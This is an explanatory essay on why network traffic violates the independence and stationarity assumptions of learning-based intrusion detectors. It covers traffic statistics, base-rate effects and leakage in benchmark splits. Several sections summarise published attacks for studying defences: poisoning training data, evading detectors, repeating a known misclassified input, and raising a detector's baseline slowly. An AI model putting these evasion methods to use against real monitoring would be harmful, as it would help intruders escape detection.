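# How network traffic violates the stationarity and i.i.d. assumptions, and how attackers exploit it

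## What learning methods assume about their data

An intrusion detector monitors traffic on a computer network and labels it as benign or as an attack. Some detectors use signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Others learn from recorded traffic, so they depend on the learning method's assumptions about its data. Most learning methods assume that the recorded examples are independent of one another and that the traffic the detector sees in use comes from the same distribution as the training traffic. Ordinary network traffic violates both assumptions, and any attacker who can send traffic can violate them deliberately.

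Traffic travels in packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header (addresses, port numbers, length) and usually a payload, which is the content. A detector can classify packets one at a time, but many work on flows. A flow is the set of packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection, summarised as a single record. The record contains numbers such as how long the connection lasted, how many packets went each way and how many bytes they carried. The detector uses these numbers, called features, to predict the label.

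Some learning detectors train on labelled examples of benign traffic and attacks. An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it may catch attacks that nobody has seen before. As early as 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* listed one drawback of anomaly detection, that an attacker might teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

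A detector's false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of benign traffic it flags. An attacker may want to raise either rate. Missed attacks let the intruder in, and false positives shut out legitimate users if the detector blocks what it flags. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a merchant who wants a competitor's sales traffic to look like an intrusion.

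### Independent examples

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if knowing one gives no information about the others and they all come from the same distribution. The stationarity assumption is that a model's training data and the data it is later used on come from the same distribution.

A learning method typically searches a family of classifiers f for the one that minimises the sum of ℓ(y, f(x)) over the training examples, plus a penalty on complicated classifiers. Here x stands for the features, y for the true label, and ℓ for the loss from predicting f(x) when the truth is y. The defender already has the labels of the training examples, so the error that matters is the error on future traffic. Barreno and colleagues explain that the stationarity assumption allows the defender to use the training error as a proxy for this future error.

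How good a stand-in can a measured error rate be? Suppose the defender has a finished detector and tests it on n fresh examples that played no part in its training. If the examples are i.i.d., Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is off by ε or more:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for n = 10,000. So 10,000 independent examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This holds for any detector and any kind of traffic, but it depends almost entirely on the examples being independent.

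Now suppose that the 10,000 flows are 100 groups of 100 identical flows, because 100 scripts each opened the same connection 100 times. The detector gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The test set then holds 100 independent results, and the formula with n = 100 gives a margin of about 13.6 points, so a measured error rate of 2% would be compatible with a true one of 15%. The effective sample size (the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the dependent ones) is 100, although the file has 10,000 lines, and the measured error rate does not reveal the difference. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare, but sharper inequalities also depend on the number of independent examples.

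### When training data and live traffic differ

A larger test set does not correct for a difference between the test data and the traffic in use. A detector's error rates on two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. This limit applies because "the detector gets this example wrong" is such an event.

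A small shift in the distribution of all traffic can come with a large rise in the false negative rate. If an attacker changes one flow in 10,000, the distribution of all traffic moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance, and the overall error rate barely changes. But the false negative rate is measured only on attacks. If the changed flows are all the attacks there are, the distribution of attacks may move by 1, the maximum distance, and the false negative rate can go from 0 to 100%.

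The stationarity assumption, that training and test data come from the same distribution, differs from stationarity in time-series statistics, where a process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Traffic that rises every morning and falls every night is not a stationary process, yet a defender who trains on randomly chosen moments of a year and tests on others from that year has training and test data from the same distribution. Conversely, an office's traffic could be a stationary process, and a detector trained in a laboratory would still face a different distribution there. Stationarity also does not imply independence, because successive values of a stationary process can depend strongly on each other, even over very long spans, as measurements of traffic volume suggest they do.

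Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in deployment, and drift is shift that develops over time. Researchers commonly classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of features and labels changes.

A change in the inputs does not alter the relation between features and label. When a company adopts video conferencing, for example, there are suddenly many long, heavy flows. They are as harmless as such flows always were, but the detector may have been trained on few of them and may have learned nothing reliable about them. When class proportions change, attacks become more or less common, but attacks and benign flows each look the same as before. The relation between features and label can also change. If intruders adopt a remote-administration tool that only the technical staff used to run, a flow record that used to be safe is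 now quite likely to be an attack. An attacker who makes hostile traffic resemble ordinary browsing causes this last kind of change for the records that the attack now resembles.

A change of class proportions looks like the mildest of these, since it leaves both the false positive and the false negative rate untouched. It can still make a detector useless. Take one that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign traffic. On a test set in which half of the flows are attacks, 99% of its alarms are genuine; this share is the detector's precision. Put the same detector on a network where one flow in 10,000 is an attack. Of a million flows, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. The overall accuracy is 99% in both settings, so accuracy gives no warning at all. (A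 detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.99% on the real network.)

Axelsson introduced the calculation with a medical test that has these rates, then applied it to a small computer installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Two records in 100,000 then belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught them all would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson assumed the intrusion rates for a site with a few dozen users, and he had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. He thought, based on studies of operators in power stations and mills, that people stop believing an alarm well before half of its signals are false. The arithmetic holds for any rates, including those faced by a detector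 whose developers tested it on equal numbers of intrusion and normal records.

### The attacker's part

Stationarity can fail without an attacker, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the assumption is also where the security problem lies. A learning algorithm has to assume something about its data to make learning tractable. Stronger assumptions let it learn from fewer examples but create more ways to fail if they are false. Stationarity is especially exposed because an attacker with some control over either the training data or the data the algorithm is later used on can break it. They conclude that violations of stationarity "comprise the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms". They say much the same of the i.i.d. assumption, which fails if attackers coordinate so that data points become correlated, or if the hostile data come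 from another distribution. Barreno and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the later paper, had already called learning under broken stationarity the crux of the problem.

Barreno and colleagues discuss an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If an attacker emails a dictionary to a user who then marks the messages as spam, every word in it looks more suspicious to the filter. Most words are rare in ordinary mail, so a few attack messages outweigh the other evidence about them. In the experiments they report, an ordinary English dictionary was enough to raise the false positive rate to 10%, which is high enough that users would turn the filter off. The attack messages come from a distribution that no legitimate correspondent or ordinary spammer would produce, but the filter treats them as a fair sample of its future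 mail.

"Fundamental" is a strong word for a claim that is partly true by definition. Anyone who alters the data a detector receives changes their distribution, so almost every attack on its accuracy counts as a violation of stationarity. Huang and colleagues also describe weaknesses that come from the model itself, such as the SpamBayes assumption that words are independent clues. The claim is perhaps best read as one about guarantees. The defender relied on a test result that was valid under one distribution, and the attacker can influence whether that distribution continues.

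They set out the contest as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for altering the training data and a procedure A(eval) for altering the data met in use.
3. The defender collects training data, including whatever A(train) has put there, and H produces a classifier f from them.
4. The classifier labels the evaluation data, including whatever A(eval) has put there, and a comparison of f(x) with the true label y for each example settles the outcome.

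The order of moves favours the attacker, because the defender commits first. Barreno and colleagues make explicit that the attacker can use both the training data and the finished classifier f to produce the evaluation distribution. The attacker can therefore select data because f misclassifies them, whereas in an ordinary learning problem the data met in use do not depend on f.

An *exploratory* attack does not use A(train). The attacker takes the classifier as it is, perhaps probes it, and looks for inputs that it mislabels. A *causative* attack uses A(train) to change what the classifier learns. These correspond roughly to evasion and poisoning in the current terminology of NIST, the US standards institute (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Evasion means shaping attack traffic so that an already trained detector accepts it. Poisoning means sending traffic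 that enters the training data and changes what the detector learns. The match is inexact because exploratory attacks include probing a detector for private facts about its training data, which is not evasion, and NIST counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning. The two sets of terms are close enough for describing an attacker who can only send traffic.

Huang and colleagues also classify attacks by their aim. An integrity attack is meant to cause false negatives, an availability attack to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and a privacy attack to extract information. Each can target a few particular inputs or a broad class of them. Most of the network cases involve integrity, because the attacker wants to get something specific through unnoticed.

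*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* argues that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but can often supply new data for it, for example through honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to collect attacks. A detector that regularly retrains on its own network's traffic gives an attacker the same opportunity. Barreno and colleagues note that the attacker's control is limited, because the sender decides what is in the packets but routers on the way may alter them and change their timing and order. They prefer to overestimate what the attacker knows, so they assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training set, since it may be possible to eavesdrop on the network while the defender collects data.

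Poisoning can also make a defender's validation results misleading. *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2017) describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories with 500 product-inspection records, each labelled pass or fail. When the simulated attacker flipped labels at random, nearly 200 had to be wrong before accuracy on clean test data dropped noticeably, and cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a test) showed the damage long before that. When the attacker instead grouped similar records into clusters and flipped whole clusters, 100 flips reduced accuracy on clean data to about 60%, while cross-validation still estimated about 90%. The held-back records had the same false labels as similar records in the training data, so the model scored well by reproducing those labels. The experiment used a single small data set, and its attacker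 could rewrite labels, which somebody who only sends traffic usually cannot do. But any defender who validates on the same pool of data that the attacker has been adding to has this problem in some form.

### Theory without the i.i.d. assumption

Learning theorists have known for decades that real data are not i.i.d., and they have produced many results for non-i.i.d. data. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) divides most of this work into results that assume identical distributions but not independence, and results that assume independence but let the distribution drift.

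Results that don't require independence usually assume a stationary mixing process, in which the dependence between two observations weakens as the time between them grows. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, proved error bounds under this assumption for support vector machines and other standard methods. A common technique is to cut the sequence into blocks and use blocks far enough apart to be nearly independent. The number of these blocks then replaces n, much as the 100 groups did above, and a correction accounts for the remaining dependence. Newer work such as *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) still assumes that the process is stationary and mixing. *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-stationary Time Series* (2022) notes that mixing is hard to verify in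 practice, and describes results that need neither stationarity nor mixing but place conditions on the discrepancy between the distributions involved.

These guarantees either do not apply to an attacker or become too weak to be useful. Mixing describes chance dependence that fades over time, but an attacker can wait a month and then send traffic that depends closely on what the detector learned at the start. Bounds for drifting data still hold when the discrepancy is large, but they then permit a large error, and the attacker controls the discrepancy. These theorems describe what usually happens when data are generated at random, so they do not limit an attacker who picks the worst case among the available inputs.

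Some learning theory allows for malicious data, and Barreno and colleagues review it. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that if an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples, no learner can in general guarantee an error rate of ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 1% error, slightly under 1% of hostile training data rules out the guarantee. This result measures error on examples from the original distribution, so it covers poisoning but not evasion. Robust statistics similarly studies what share of bad data an estimate can tolerate before an attacker can move it anywhere. Another approach makes no assumptions about the data and combines the predictions of several classifiers, with a guarantee that the combination will do almost as well in the long run as the best of them. That guarantee still holds when every classifier misses the attack, so it does not ensure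 detection. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that most defences are used because they appear to work.

In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) distinguished attacks on the "identical" part of the i.i.d. assumption from attacks on the "independent" part. He observed that most research on hostile inputs concerns the first kind, in which the attacker slightly modifies ordinary examples and so changes the distribution of the classifier's inputs. The experimenter still picks the starting examples independently at random and reports an average. An attack on independence can be much simpler. The attacker submits ordinary examples until the classifier makes a mistake, then resubmits that example repeatedly.

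If a classifier's error rate is r, an attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. In Goodfellow's example, an image classifier has an error rate of 2% and the attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, which brings the error rate over the whole run to 99.51%. To keep that rate at 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. The 2% was a correct measurement of the error rate on examples that nobody had selected, and Hoeffding's inequality would have bounded it to within 1.4 points for such examples.

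(The separation between the two kinds of attack is less clean than the labels suggest, since a stream of 9,950 copies does not have the original distribution either. What it does show is that the attacker need not craft anything.)

The attack depends on feedback. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who risks arrest each time they test a disguise on a guard with someone who uploads forged images from anonymous accounts and sees which ones pass. An attacker can learn a good deal from a detector that visibly blocks connections, but much less from one that silently alerts an analyst, unless the attacker has a copy of the detector to practise on.

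He presents his paper as a proposal without results, and its toy defence is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to judge one it has seen before. He concedes that this would fail wherever legitimate users send the same thing twice, and on a network they do so constantly. He concludes that a fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that models will have to keep changing after deployment. The obvious way to do this for an intrusion detector is to retrain it on recent traffic, but the attacker sends some of that traffic.

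## Traffic measurements that show dependence and changing averages

Until the early 1990s, engineers usually modelled packet arrivals as a Poisson process, as they had long done with telephone calls. Arrivals in a Poisson process are independent and come at a constant average rate, so the number in one second gives no information about the number in the next. The gaps between arrivals follow an exponential distribution. Counts over longer intervals quickly become smooth because the random ups and downs cancel. If real traffic behaved this way, a defender could learn the normal volume of a link within minutes and treat any sizeable excess as suspicious.

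### Ethernet and wide-area recordings

Leland, Taqqu and colleagues (1994), in *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic (Extended Version)*, tested the model on traffic at Bellcore, a research company for the US telephone industry. Ethernet is the standard technology for connecting computers within a building. Between August 1989 and February 1992 they made four recordings, each 21 to 48 hours long with about 28 million packets. Their monitor recorded the length of every packet and its arrival time to within 100 microseconds. Two recordings came from a laboratory network with about 140 machines, one from a cable that also carried traffic between Bellcore and the Internet, and one from the building's backbone.

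Leland and colleagues plotted the August 1989 packet counts at five time scales, using intervals from 10 milliseconds to 100 seconds. The plots looked alike, and at every scale bursts consisted of smaller bursts separated by quieter stretches. Simulated Poisson-type traffic with a comparable arrival rate and packet size looked like featureless noise once the intervals exceeded a few hundred milliseconds. They called the real traffic self-similar, meaning its statistical pattern stays the same when the time scale changes.

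The following year, Paxson and Floyd (1995), in *Wide Area Traffic*, examined 24 recordings from links between distant sites. One of them, which Karagiannis, Molle and colleagues later reanalysed in *A Nonstationary Poisson View of Internet Traffic*, covers one hour and about 1.3 million packets at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. Paxson and Floyd found that the Poisson model fit the times when users start sessions, such as remote logins, if the rate could change from hour to hour. Other connections deviated considerably from the model, and it badly underestimated the bursts of packets within remote-login sessions. This makes sense if people decide to start work independently of one another, while the connections and packets that follow result from the same decision. A user session is then much closer to an independent example than a packet or a flow is.

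### Long-range dependence

Let r(k) be the correlation between the traffic volumes of two intervals that are k intervals apart. In the older models, r(k) falls exponentially, so intervals a little way apart are practically independent. In a process with long-range dependence, r(k) falls only like k^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, which is so slow that the sum of all the correlations is infinite. Researchers usually express the strength of the dependence by the Hurst parameter H = 1 − β/2, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for such processes and is higher when the dependence is stronger.

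For an exactly self-similar process,

r(k) = ½·[(k+1)^(2H) − 2k^(2H) + (k−1)^(2H)]

With H = 0.8, the correlation between neighbouring intervals is 0.52. It falls to 0.08 at a distance of 100 intervals and 0.012 at 10,000. If the correlation fell exponentially from the same starting point, it would be below 10^(−28) at a distance of 100. Each distant correlation is small, but there are very many of them and they are all positive, so their sum is large.

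Averaging over longer blocks does not remove the dependence. The averages of two adjacent blocks have a correlation of 0.52, whether a block lasts a second or an hour. Learning theory's technique of counting well-separated blocks still works here in principle, but longer blocks need longer gaps between them, which leaves few blocks to use.

Leland and colleagues used three methods to estimate H for the bytes sent in a normal hour of August 1989, and got 0.79, 0.80 and 0.82. For packet counts in normal hours, H ranged from about 0.85 to 0.95 across the four recordings. H tended to be higher in busy hours than in quiet ones. They acknowledged that all the recordings came from one company and that they could monitor only one network at a time, so the recordings do not represent local networks in general.

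### What dependence does to an alarm threshold

If σ² is the variance of the volume in one interval, the average over m intervals has the variance

σ²·m^(−β) = σ²·m^(2H−2)

where independent intervals would give σ²/m. For the purpose of estimating an average, m dependent intervals are therefore worth m^(2−2H) independent ones. With H = 0.8 the exponent is 0.4, and 10,000 intervals are worth about 40. The normal hour at Bellcore, which contained 360,000 intervals of 10 milliseconds, is worth about 167. With H = 0.9, 10,000 intervals are worth only about six. The 10,000 flows of the earlier Hoeffding example shrank to 100 because scripts repeated themselves, but here the loss is larger and nobody has repeated anything.

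Suppose a detector averages traffic volume over 100 intervals and raises an alarm when the average is too high. The defender knows the volume's long-run mean and standard deviation, σ, exactly, and assumes that the intervals are independent and that their average is Gaussian. The standard deviation of the average should then be 0.1σ. The defender sets the threshold three of these standard deviations, or 0.3σ, above the mean and expects a false alarm in 0.13% of cases.

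With H = 0.8, the real standard deviation is 100^(−0.2)·σ, or about 0.4σ. The threshold is then only 0.75 real standard deviations above the mean, and harmless traffic exceeds it about 23% of the time. If each interval lasts 10 milliseconds, the detector makes one decision a second, and the defender gets about 800 false alarms an hour instead of five. The false alarms also tend to come in runs, because one high average makes another more likely.

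To restore the intended rate, the defender must raise the threshold to about 1.2σ, four times as high. An attacker who adds a constant volume to every interval raises the average by that amount. Adding 0.3σ would have set off the original alarm half the time, but the attacker must now add about 1.2σ to face the same chance of detection.

Averaging over a longer period narrows this margin, but slowly. With H = 0.8, the defender has to observe for 32 times as long to halve it, compared with four times as long if the measurements were independent. Returning to a threshold of 0.3σ at the intended false alarm rate takes 100,000 intervals. That is nearly 17 minutes instead of the planned one second, and many attacks end before then.

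(Real counts are also less tidy than the Gaussian assumption. Cao, Cleveland and colleagues, in *Internet Traffic Tends Toward Poisson and Independent as the Load Increases*, found that a log-normal distribution, which has a longer upper tail, fits packet counts much better unless a great many connections are active. The 23% illustrates the size of the problem and does not predict the rate on any particular link.)

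### Heavy-tailed transfers

The usual explanation for long-range dependence is that a few transfers are enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a size u falls only as a power of u:

P(size > u) ≈ c·u^(−α), with α below 2

Cao and colleagues report that α is often between 1 and 2 for files sent over the Internet, which means that file sizes have a finite mean but infinite variance. Each source can be modeled as on while it sends a file and off otherwise. Most files keep a source on only briefly, but a few keep it on for hours, so the same transfer contributes traffic to intervals hours apart. For the sum of many such sources with heavy-tailed sending times, the standard result is H = (3 − α)/2, so an α of 1.4 gives H = 0.8.

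This also affects detectors that judge single flows. If sizes follow a Pareto distribution (the simplest heavy-tailed one) with α = 1.4, the largest 1% of transfers contain about 27% of all bytes. The sample variance never settles, because eventually a transfer arrives that is much larger than all earlier ones. The threshold in a rule such as "flag any flow more than three standard deviations above the mean" therefore depends on which large transfers occurred during training. A nightly backup and the theft of a database may both be far outside the usual range, and size alone will not distinguish them.

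### Averages that move

Apart from dependence, traffic volume also changes with the time of day. In the January 1990 recording from Bellcore, the busy late-morning hour had eight times as many bytes as the quiet evening hour. If a detector used one threshold for the whole day, that threshold would have to be above the busy hour's volume, so an attacker could multiply the evening traffic several times without reaching it.

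Office networks usually have a weekly cycle too, which a two-day recording cannot show. One way to account for this cycle is to keep a separate baseline for each hour of the week. That makes 168 baselines, and a year of recording provides 52 examples for each, some from holidays and some from before the last change to the network.

Changes to the network are hard to anticipate. In the second half of 1989 the Bellcore laboratory was rapidly replacing its workstations with faster ones. Between the August and October recordings, the busy-hour load rose from 15.1% to 30.7% of network capacity. A baseline from August would have been badly wrong in October, even without an attack. Bratus, Kotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dartmouth Internet Security Testbed (DIST)*, call such upheavals "net-quakes". They ran 210 wireless monitors in ten campus buildings and expected substantial changes within a few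 years on any working network, and sooner at a university, where students and staff adopt new applications early. After one unannounced reorganisation of network addresses, they learned that they needed a backup way to reach their own monitors. Their report is based on experience running the system and contains no measurements of how far traffic shifted.

Routes change as well. Karagiannis and colleagues cite a study in which about 10% of commercial Internet routes lasted a few hours or less. A new route can move flows onto a link or off it. It can also relieve congestion far away, which speeds up connections that pass through both places. Karagiannis and colleagues suggested routing changes as a possible cause of the rate changes they saw but did not test this.

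In a flash crowd, many people visit one site at once, perhaps because of a news report. By volume alone, this can look the same as a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic to make it unusable. A detector can also make the reverse mistake and accept an attack as normal traffic. One of the backbone recordings that Karagiannis and colleagues used, 20 minutes from August 2002, contained a flood of packets sent by UDP, a protocol that does not first set up a connection. UDP made up 41% of the packets in the direction of the flood and 7% in the other direction. The flood did not undermine their study of arrival times, but an anomaly detector trained on those 20 minutes would have learned to treat such a flood as normal.

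### Dependence or a changing average?

Some of the apparent long-range dependence may come from a changing average. If traffic is heavy all morning and light all evening, any two morning intervals are both above the overall average, however far apart they are, so the formula for correlation gives a positive number. Karagiannis and colleagues compare this to two insects wandering about a garden, whose movements look unrelated to somebody in the garden but almost perfectly correlated to an observer in space, because the turning Earth carries both along.

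The standard ways of estimating H do not reliably distinguish long-range dependence from a changing average. Karagiannis, Molle and Faloutsos (2004), in *Long-Range Dependence*, tried them on artificial series with known properties. Four of the methods indicated long-range dependence in a cosine wave with independent noise, which has none. On series with a steady trend, the Whittle method always gave an H of 0.99. The methods disagreed even on series that did have long-range dependence, and those that work directly with averages over time gave values more than 20% too low.

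This weakens the 1994 result somewhat, because Leland and colleagues used the Whittle method for their confidence intervals. But they analysed single hours, in which the daily cycle changes little, and their estimates stayed steady as they lengthened the intervals. They also conceded that no finite recording can settle whether traffic has long-range dependence, because that property is defined by behaviour as the time span grows without limit.

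Cao, Cleveland and colleagues (2001), in *On the Nonstationarity of Internet Traffic*, studied nine links and found that as the rate of new connections rises, arrivals become locally more like a Poisson process and successive packet sizes become more nearly independent. A detector that rescales its threshold to the current average could therefore still be wrong, because the distribution of traffic around that average also differs between busy and quiet periods.

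The reanalysis by Karagiannis and colleagues covered the old Bellcore data and recordings from 2002 and 2003, mostly from a fast link of a large US provider. On the newer recordings they found three regimes:

| Time scale | What they found |
|---|---|
| Below a second | Poisson arrivals. Gaps between packets passed a test of independence for about 20,000 packets in a row on average, which is less than a second of traffic |
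| Several seconds | A rate that stays roughly constant for a while and then changes abruptly |
| Seconds and above | Long-range dependence, with H mostly between 0.7 and 0.85 |

Karagiannis and colleagues then found that the correlations persisted when measured against the overall average but vanished almost at once when measured against a moving average that followed the local rate. The moving average itself still had an H of about 0.8 at long time scales, so the dependence remained in the movement of the average. A Poisson process with a wandering rate and a process with long-range dependence seem to be two descriptions of the same traffic. The researchers left open what makes the rate wander.

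If traffic is a stationary process with long-range dependence, it has a fixed long-run average that takes a very long time to estimate, whereas if its rate wanders without limit, no such average exists. The difference matters less to a defender than one might expect, because in both cases recent traffic is a better guide than last month's average. A sensible detector therefore follows the recent level, and an attacker who raises that level slowly enough may never trigger an alert.

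### Busier links

Leland and colleagues concluded that combining more sources typically makes traffic burstier. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in 2,526 recordings from 15 links. Each recording lasted 90 seconds or five minutes, and the average number of active connections ranged from 6 to 16,000. As the number of connections c grew, the standard deviation of the packet counts fell relative to their mean, roughly in proportion to 1/√c. The correlation between packet counts in different intervals did not change with c.

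Much of the contradiction comes from the word "burstier". H measures how persistently traffic stays above or below its average, and Leland and colleagues used it as their measure of burstiness. It does not measure how far traffic strays. On a busy link the excursions last as long as elsewhere but are smaller in proportion. (A real disagreement remains, because Leland and colleagues found that H itself rose with load. Cao and colleagues found no such rise, on faster links and over much shorter recordings.)

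Adding independent sources together produces this pattern. If m independent sources each have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their total has mean mμ and standard deviation √m·σ, with the same correlation over time as a single source. A link with 100 times as many connections therefore has a standard deviation one tenth as large relative to its mean, but ten times as large in bytes. A threshold set at a given number of standard deviations then allows ten times as many extra bytes. This makes a flood that is large relative to normal traffic easier to detect on the busier link, but a small data theft harder to detect.

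The calculation is valid only if the sources are independent, and a flash crowd or a coordinated attack makes their traffic rise together. Even a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of 10,000 sources makes the standard deviation of the total 3.3 times as large as it would be if the sources were independent.

Karagiannis and colleagues conjectured that growth would make backbone traffic even better behaved. The newest recording in their 2004 review dates from January of that year, before streaming video and cloud services changed the traffic on those links. They also warned that traffic might behave differently on the slower links at the edge of the network, where an organisation normally puts its intrusion detector. The formulas above hold for any H, but values of H measured in 1989 or 2003 are too old to use for setting a threshold today.

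### Is traffic too variable for anomaly detection?

Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that variability is one reason anomaly detection is harder than most other uses of machine learning. They wrote that even within one network, bandwidth, connection duration and application mix can vary so much that they are unpredictable over seconds to hours. Ordinary traffic constantly produces unfamiliar but harmless activity, and each resulting alarm takes up an analyst's time. Bratus and colleagues likewise thought that researchers need access to real networks partly to find out whether "normal" traffic can be meaningfully defined.

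The best reply is probably that defenders can choose to monitor quantities that vary less. Sommer and Paxson themselves noted that traffic is more stable over hours or days, and the results on busy links show that totals vary less, relative to their size, as the number of connections grows. Defenders can also subtract daily cycles or look for specific behavior, such as an office printer that starts contacting servers abroad, which is suspicious at any volume. But looking for specific behavior detects only the attacks that somebody anticipated, which gives up part of the original appeal of anomaly detection. Monitoring totals doesn't require anticipating each attack, and it works well against floods. It does little against an intruder who needs only a few flows, because these barely change the totals on a busy link.

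## Benchmark data sets split at random

A detector has to judge flows one at a time to catch an intruder who needs only a few. Researchers usually develop such detectors on benchmark data sets, which are public recordings of traffic with a label on every flow. They train on one part of the recording and test on the rest. According to Pekár, Plný and Hynek's *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), the most common way to divide it is a random split, which assigns each flow to one of the parts by chance. Both parts then have the same distribution, but the test set contains close copies of the training data because flows depend on one another.

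In the earlier file of 10,000 flows, 100 scripts each opened the same connection 100 times. If the defender trains on a random 80% of the flows and tests on the rest, each script contributes about 80 flows to the training set and 20 to the test set. A program that stores the training flows and looks up each test flow among them will score 100%, but that score doesn't measure how it would handle a script that isn't in the file.

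Far fewer copies are enough to cause trouble. If g identical flows exist and the defender trains on a share p of the data, a test flow has at least one copy in the training set with a probability of about

1 − (1 − p)^(g−1)

If a random split puts a fraction p = 0.8 of the flows in the training set, the chance that a test flow has a copy there is 80% when identical flows come in pairs and 96% when they come in groups of three. Suppose that 80% of the test flows have a copy in the training set, and that the classifier gets all of these right but only 60% of the others. Its measured accuracy is then 92%, although its accuracy on new traffic is only 60%.

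Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, looked for such copies in 12 widely used data sets. They described each flow by the sizes, directions and timing of its packets, and found that over 50% of the flows were redundant in more than half of the data sets. Encrypted traffic is repetitive because protocols prescribe the opening exchange, many people request the same resources, and bots and automatic updates repeat the same actions.

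They then tested a classifier that is close to a lookup table. It finds the training flow with the smallest summed differences in packet size, direction and timing, and copies its label. On CIC-IDS-2017, a popular intrusion data set, a tuned version reached 99.84%, against 99.93% for the best published method they compared it with. Over all 15 tasks, it averaged 2.88 points behind. It also did better on data sets with more duplicates (a rank correlation of 0.74), although repetitive traffic might be easier to classify for other reasons.

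Jerabek and colleagues concede that copies are harmless if they would also occur in real use. An office computer that requests the same update every day will keep doing so, and recognising that request should count towards a detector's score. Copies that exist only because somebody ran one script many times during the recording are a problem, because with a random split both kinds count towards the score.

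### How test data leak into training

A random split leaks information most directly when it assigns individual packets, rather than whole flows, to the training and test sets. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies of encrypted traffic do this, so packets from one flow end up in both sets. TCP, the protocol behind many connections, numbers the bytes of a flow consecutively from a starting value that modern systems choose more or less at random. Two packets with the same ports and nearby sequence numbers therefore probably belong to the same flow. A classifier that saw one of them in training can use these fields to label the other without learning anything about the application.

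Splitting by flow prevents this, but flows from one capture session (a single continuous recording) still share machines, software and network conditions. An attack tool that opens thousands of connections in one session produces thousands of similar flows.

Random splits cause a further problem for detectors that take sequences of flows as input, because the sequences can overlap. If each example is a window of T consecutive flows and the next window starts s flows later, with s < T, neighbouring windows share T − s flows. With T = 20 and s = 1, they share 19 of their 20 flows, and a random split will almost always put some neighbour of a test window into the training set.

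Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *ST-GAT*, avoid the overlap by setting s equal to T, and call their framework leakage-free. But they assign windows to the training and test sets by a stratified split, which keeps the class proportions equal but doesn't keep the windows in order, so consecutive windows from the same attack can still end up in different sets. Parkar and colleagues leave a test on contiguous blocks of time to future work.

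Leakage can also come from preparing the data. Many classifiers need features on a common scale, so researchers often convert each feature to a range from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

If researchers scale features using the minimum and maximum of the whole file before splitting it, information about the test data leaks into the training data. The effect can be large because transfer sizes have heavy tails. Suppose the biggest training transfer is 1 GB and the test set contains a theft of 100 GB. Scaling with limits from the whole file gives the theft a value of 1 and puts all training transfers below about 0.01. If the limits come from the training set alone, the theft gets a value of about 100, as it would on a live network, and this is far outside the range the classifier was trained on. Parkar and colleagues cite Bouke and Abdullah, who found in 2023 that leakage during data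 preparation raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.0%.

To prevent this, Pekár and colleagues recommend splitting the data before estimating anything from them. They add that a feature such as "connections from this host in the last minute" must count only earlier flows, because a live detector cannot count later ones.

### Time-based and disjoint splits

A time-based split trains on the earlier part of a recording and tests on the later part. The test set still contains copies of training traffic that recur naturally, but it also exposes the classifier to whatever changed after the training period. An endpoint-disjoint split excludes some machines from training and tests on their traffic. A capture-disjoint split does the same with whole recordings.

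Jerabek and colleagues compared random and time-based splits of internet backbone traffic that used QUIC, a newer encrypted protocol. The task was to identify the web service behind each flow. Their nearest-neighbour classifier scored 79.41% on a random split. When they trained it on one week of traffic, it scored 75.53%, 71.88% and 70.99% on the next three weeks. They conclude that the random split inflated performance by at least 3.5%.

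Drift accounts for some of that gap. In the first test week, Google changed the certificates of most of its services, which altered the packet sizes. Accuracy fell another 4.5 points by the third week, although the splitting method stayed the same, so drift alone can change the score by as much as the supposed leakage. Tests on several years of later traffic measure drift better. The gap may also be smaller for other classifiers, because a nearest-neighbour method depends on copies more than most.

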